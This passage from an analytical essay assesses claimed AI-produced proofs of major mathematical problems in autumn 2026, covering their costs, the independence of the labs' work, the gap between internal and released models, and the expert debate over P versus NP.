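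The November results give different bounds, which is also evidence against copying, because a lab that had copied Anthropic's argument could have claimed the stronger bound. In this respect they are better evidence of independent work than the two ETH papers, whose bounds agree.

Accounts differ on how similar the two labs' methods are. Aaronson, who says he understands little of the proofs so far, thinks the techniques look similar. He describes both as some form of "compression" followed by diagonalization, which means constructing an object that differs from everything on a list. 新智元 reports that the labs used different approaches. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that some ideas are similar but some key steps differ, which is compatible with both descriptions.

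Shared mathematics may matter more here than it did for ETH. Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity that Anthropic's proof uses a variant of Volker Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, a theory that compares tensors by taking many copies of them. Claude's ETH paper also cites work in this area. Both labs' models may have learned from the literature or from earlier successes that this theory was useful.

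The two cases together make pure coincidence less likely, but they can also make the labs' progress look more closely matched than it is. A company with a finished proof has a strong reason to publish it as soon as a rival announces the same theorem, so two discoveries made weeks apart would appear on the same day. For VP ≠ VNP, 张 and 新智元 report only when the proofs were released, not when they were found.

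### Finding a proof and formalizing one

Claude found the core ETH algorithm with 14 million output tokens. It used roughly 6 billion, more than 400 times as many, to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, although mathematicians had known a proof for three decades.

The difference comes from how much detail a Lean proof requires. A paper can state in one sentence that a random grouping spreads the bits almost evenly, but a Lean proof needs definitions of the groupings and the bits, a bound on the probability of a bad grouping, and every inequality in between. Fermat's Last Theorem rests on large parts of modern number theory, so formalizing it takes an enormous amount of work even if no single step is hard.

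The 6 billion tokens come to about 460 per line of the final proof. A line of Lean usually takes far fewer, so most of the output must have been reasoning, failed attempts and revisions. Lean can check each small piece of a proof immediately, so a model can work on thousands of pieces in parallel and correct its mistakes as it goes.

The cost of finding a proof depends on how many wrong ideas the model tries first, even if the right idea takes only a few pages, as the identity for two crossing diagonals does. A search may cost little because the model is good, because the idea is close to known ones, or because the model is lucky. The total cost of one successful search doesn't show which explanation is right. That total also probably excludes the cost of the Lean proof of the ETH result.

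OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations apparently took far more computation than the successful ETH run. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that an unreleased model took 88 hours and that OpenAI used 10,000 agents. At 100 tokens per second, one agent working for all 88 hours would write about 32 million tokens, more than twice the ETH figure. Even if the 10,000 agents were active only 1% of the time on average, they would have written about 3 billion tokens.

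### What 14 million tokens would cost

Anthropic has no public price for its internal model. It charged $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.5, a public model released in November 2025. At that price, 14 million tokens would cost $350 and 6 billion would cost $150,000.

The true cost of the discovery was certainly higher. An internal model may cost more to run, and it also costs money for the model to read text, including its own earlier notes. If Anthropic made a hundred attempts of the same length, the output alone would cost $35,000 at the same price. These figures exclude the cost of training the model.

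Even so, $35,000 is less than a university typically spends on a researcher in a year. A company that already has a capable model can afford the computation to try hundreds of open problems, as long as most of them need no more of it than ETH did. Checking and explaining the results may well cost more than finding them.

### How much the models did alone

Even if people chose the problem and helped present the result, having a model find the core algorithm with "no human input" is a large change from using one to check calculations or search the literature.

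Outside researchers have since described similar work with a model they could name. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic algorithm that finds a minimum spanning tree in linear time. Such a tree connects all the points of a network without forming a loop, using links with the lowest possible total weight. The best earlier deterministic algorithm was slower by a factor that grows with the size of the input. The factor hardly exceeds 4 on any real input, but removing it had been an open problem for decades.

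In a passage that Aaronson quotes, the three write that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified, simplified and clarified the proof. Their account supports Anthropic's because they have no evident stake in the model's reputation, and they also report that a model supplied the central ideas and people worked on the proof afterwards.

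### Internal and released models

Both ETH proofs came from unreleased models, so they showed what the companies could do, but not what their customers could do.

GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, was public by mid-November. The spanning tree algorithm appeared about five weeks after the ETH discoveries. This suggests that the public is at most months behind the labs on some research problems, though a spanning tree algorithm is hard to compare with a refutation of ETH. The labs' internal models have also presumably improved since October.

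Released models were already useful for simplifying proofs. In early October OpenAI published a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, a hypothetical exception to the expected behavior of prime numbers, do not exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Ben Green of Oxford obtained an elegant reformulation through conversations with Astra, and that others used Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to refine it. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, shortened the proof to three pages. Simplifying a proof is easier than discovering one, because the theorem is already known to be true and the model can start from an existing proof.

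Outsiders could measure the gap more directly by asking a released model to prove or refute ETH without internet access. The model would have to be one trained before 26 October, because the training data of later models may include the answer. A hundred runs would cost perhaps $35,000 in output tokens at the price above. If several runs succeeded, the internal models' lead would look small, at least on this problem. It would look larger if all of them failed, though the prompts and the tools available to the model could also affect the result.

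### What outsiders cannot see

The labs publish their proofs and seldom describe their failures. If one lab solved ten famous problems after trying 20, and another solved ten after trying 1,000, their publications would look the same, although the first lab's model would be far more reliable. OpenAI's 712 papers show that its output is very large, but not how often its attempts succeed. Without the prompts, readers also can't judge how much help the model had in a successful run.

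Outsiders can see some of the models' failures. Any lab that could settle P versus NP would want to, and Aaronson thinks the AI companies have certainly noticed the possibility, so it seems fair to assume that they have tried. The problem is still open, so the models have limits even in the field where they have done so well. But this is only one visible failure, on an exceptionally hard problem.

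Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, also writes that several reliable sources have made him "virtually certain" that the companies have important unpublished results in cryptography, though he is much less sure what the results are. If he is right, the public record can understate what the models can do, even though it also doesn't show how often they fail.

A lab could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing its list of problems, the prompts and a token limit before running the model, and then reporting every outcome. For results already published, it could release the number of runs and the full text of the successful run.

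### One result and a run of results

The ETH result alone shows that a model can settle a famous conjecture, by Anthropic's account without mathematical help. Novaknown reports that Holger Dell, a computer scientist at the IT University of Copenhagen who wasn't involved, told *Science* that the result was clearly a major breakthrough. But a single success could reflect luck or an undisclosed hint. It could also mean the problem was easier than people had thought, as the short follow-up proofs suggest.

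The other results of autumn 2026 make these explanations much less convincing.

| Made public | Result | Company or researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI |
| 6 October | 712 papers, including one on Landau–Siegel zeros | OpenAI |
| 26 October | Refutation of ETH | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic, OpenAI |
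| 23 November | Minimum spanning trees in linear time | Khanna, Putterman and Song, with GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 24 November | Exact exponent of matrix multiplication | OpenAI |

These problems come from several fields and require different kinds of argument, so the models' ability doesn't seem limited to constructions they can test as they go. Refuting ETH required such a construction, an algorithm, but proving VP ≠ VNP required showing that no small circuit exists. OpenAI showed in October that two n × n matrices can be multiplied in about n^(9/4) steps, and in November it also proved that no method has a smaller exponent. Aaronson had expected any proof that the exponent exceeds 2 to be almost as hard as proving P ≠ NP.

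Luck can't explain so many successes at two companies. The number of results also partly addresses the worry about hints, because people would have needed to know most of the answers already to give hints that solved dozens of problems. But the results don't give a success rate or show that each one involved as little human help as Anthropic reports for ETH. Aaronson calls the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the "Alpöge/Anthropic" proof, after Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, so a person may have had a larger part in that one.

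### Does this bring a proof of P ≠ NP closer?

Fortnow and Aaronson both take the models' abilities seriously, but they disagree about how close a resolution of P versus NP is. In his 24 November post about VP ≠ VNP, Fortnow called the result the year's most important in computational complexity so far, but wrote that P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine". A day later, Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

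Fortnow argues on mathematical grounds that the new proof supplies no technique for proving limits on general computation. Algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computation, so limits on them may be much easier to prove. For example, one can test whether an algebraic circuit computes a nonzero polynomial by trying random inputs, because a nonzero polynomial of moderate degree is rarely zero at a random point. The corresponding question for logic circuits is whether any input makes the output true. If only one input does, random trials can easily miss it, and the problem is NP-complete even for very simple circuits.

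Aaronson argues more from the pace of events. In two days he had seen several lower bounds he had doubted he would live to see, and he expects more. Fortnow published his post before the matrix multiplication result appeared, but he hasn't changed his mind since. In a December post, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, he stood by an old prediction that he won't see a proof in his lifetime.

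Fortnow has the better argument about the existing proofs, which leave a large gap between algebraic and ordinary computation. But his conclusion also covers methods that nobody has found yet, and on those the recent record favors Aaronson. A few months earlier, most experts would have said that no approach to VP ≠ VNP was close to working either. In 张's report, Tom Gur of Cambridge says the proofs go far beyond earlier techniques, while Varun Kanade of Oxford says P versus NP will need new methods. Gur and Kanade can both be right if models keep producing new methods.

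The ETH refutation has little bearing on whether P equals NP. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation and raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. The models' abilities matter much more for how soon someone will prove P ≠ NP, which these figures don't measure.

### Solving and understanding

In September, before either ETH paper appeared, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They also said companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark.

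The ETH result supports their distinction. After the refutation, researchers still had to work out which ETH-based bounds survive and what to assume instead. The refutation is also little evidence of whether a model could have proposed a hypothesis as fruitful as ETH, since Impagliazzo and Paturi had already posed the problem and explained why it mattered.

A famous problem still has an advantage over most tests as a measure of capability. Nobody knows the answer in advance, so a model can't have memorized it, and the company reporting the result doesn't set the difficulty. The medallists' objection is stronger against the claim that solving a problem is the same as progress in mathematics than against the claim that the models can now do work that experts had failed to do for decades.

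Aaronson agrees that understanding may take years, even though he assumes that proofs directly from the two companies are correct unless he hears otherwise. Models may shorten that time. Quanta Magazine reports that Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who wrote another proof about Landau–Siegel zeros, generally asks a model for the main ideas of an AI paper instead of reading it directly. He then tries to fill in the details himself and goes back to the model when he gets stuck.
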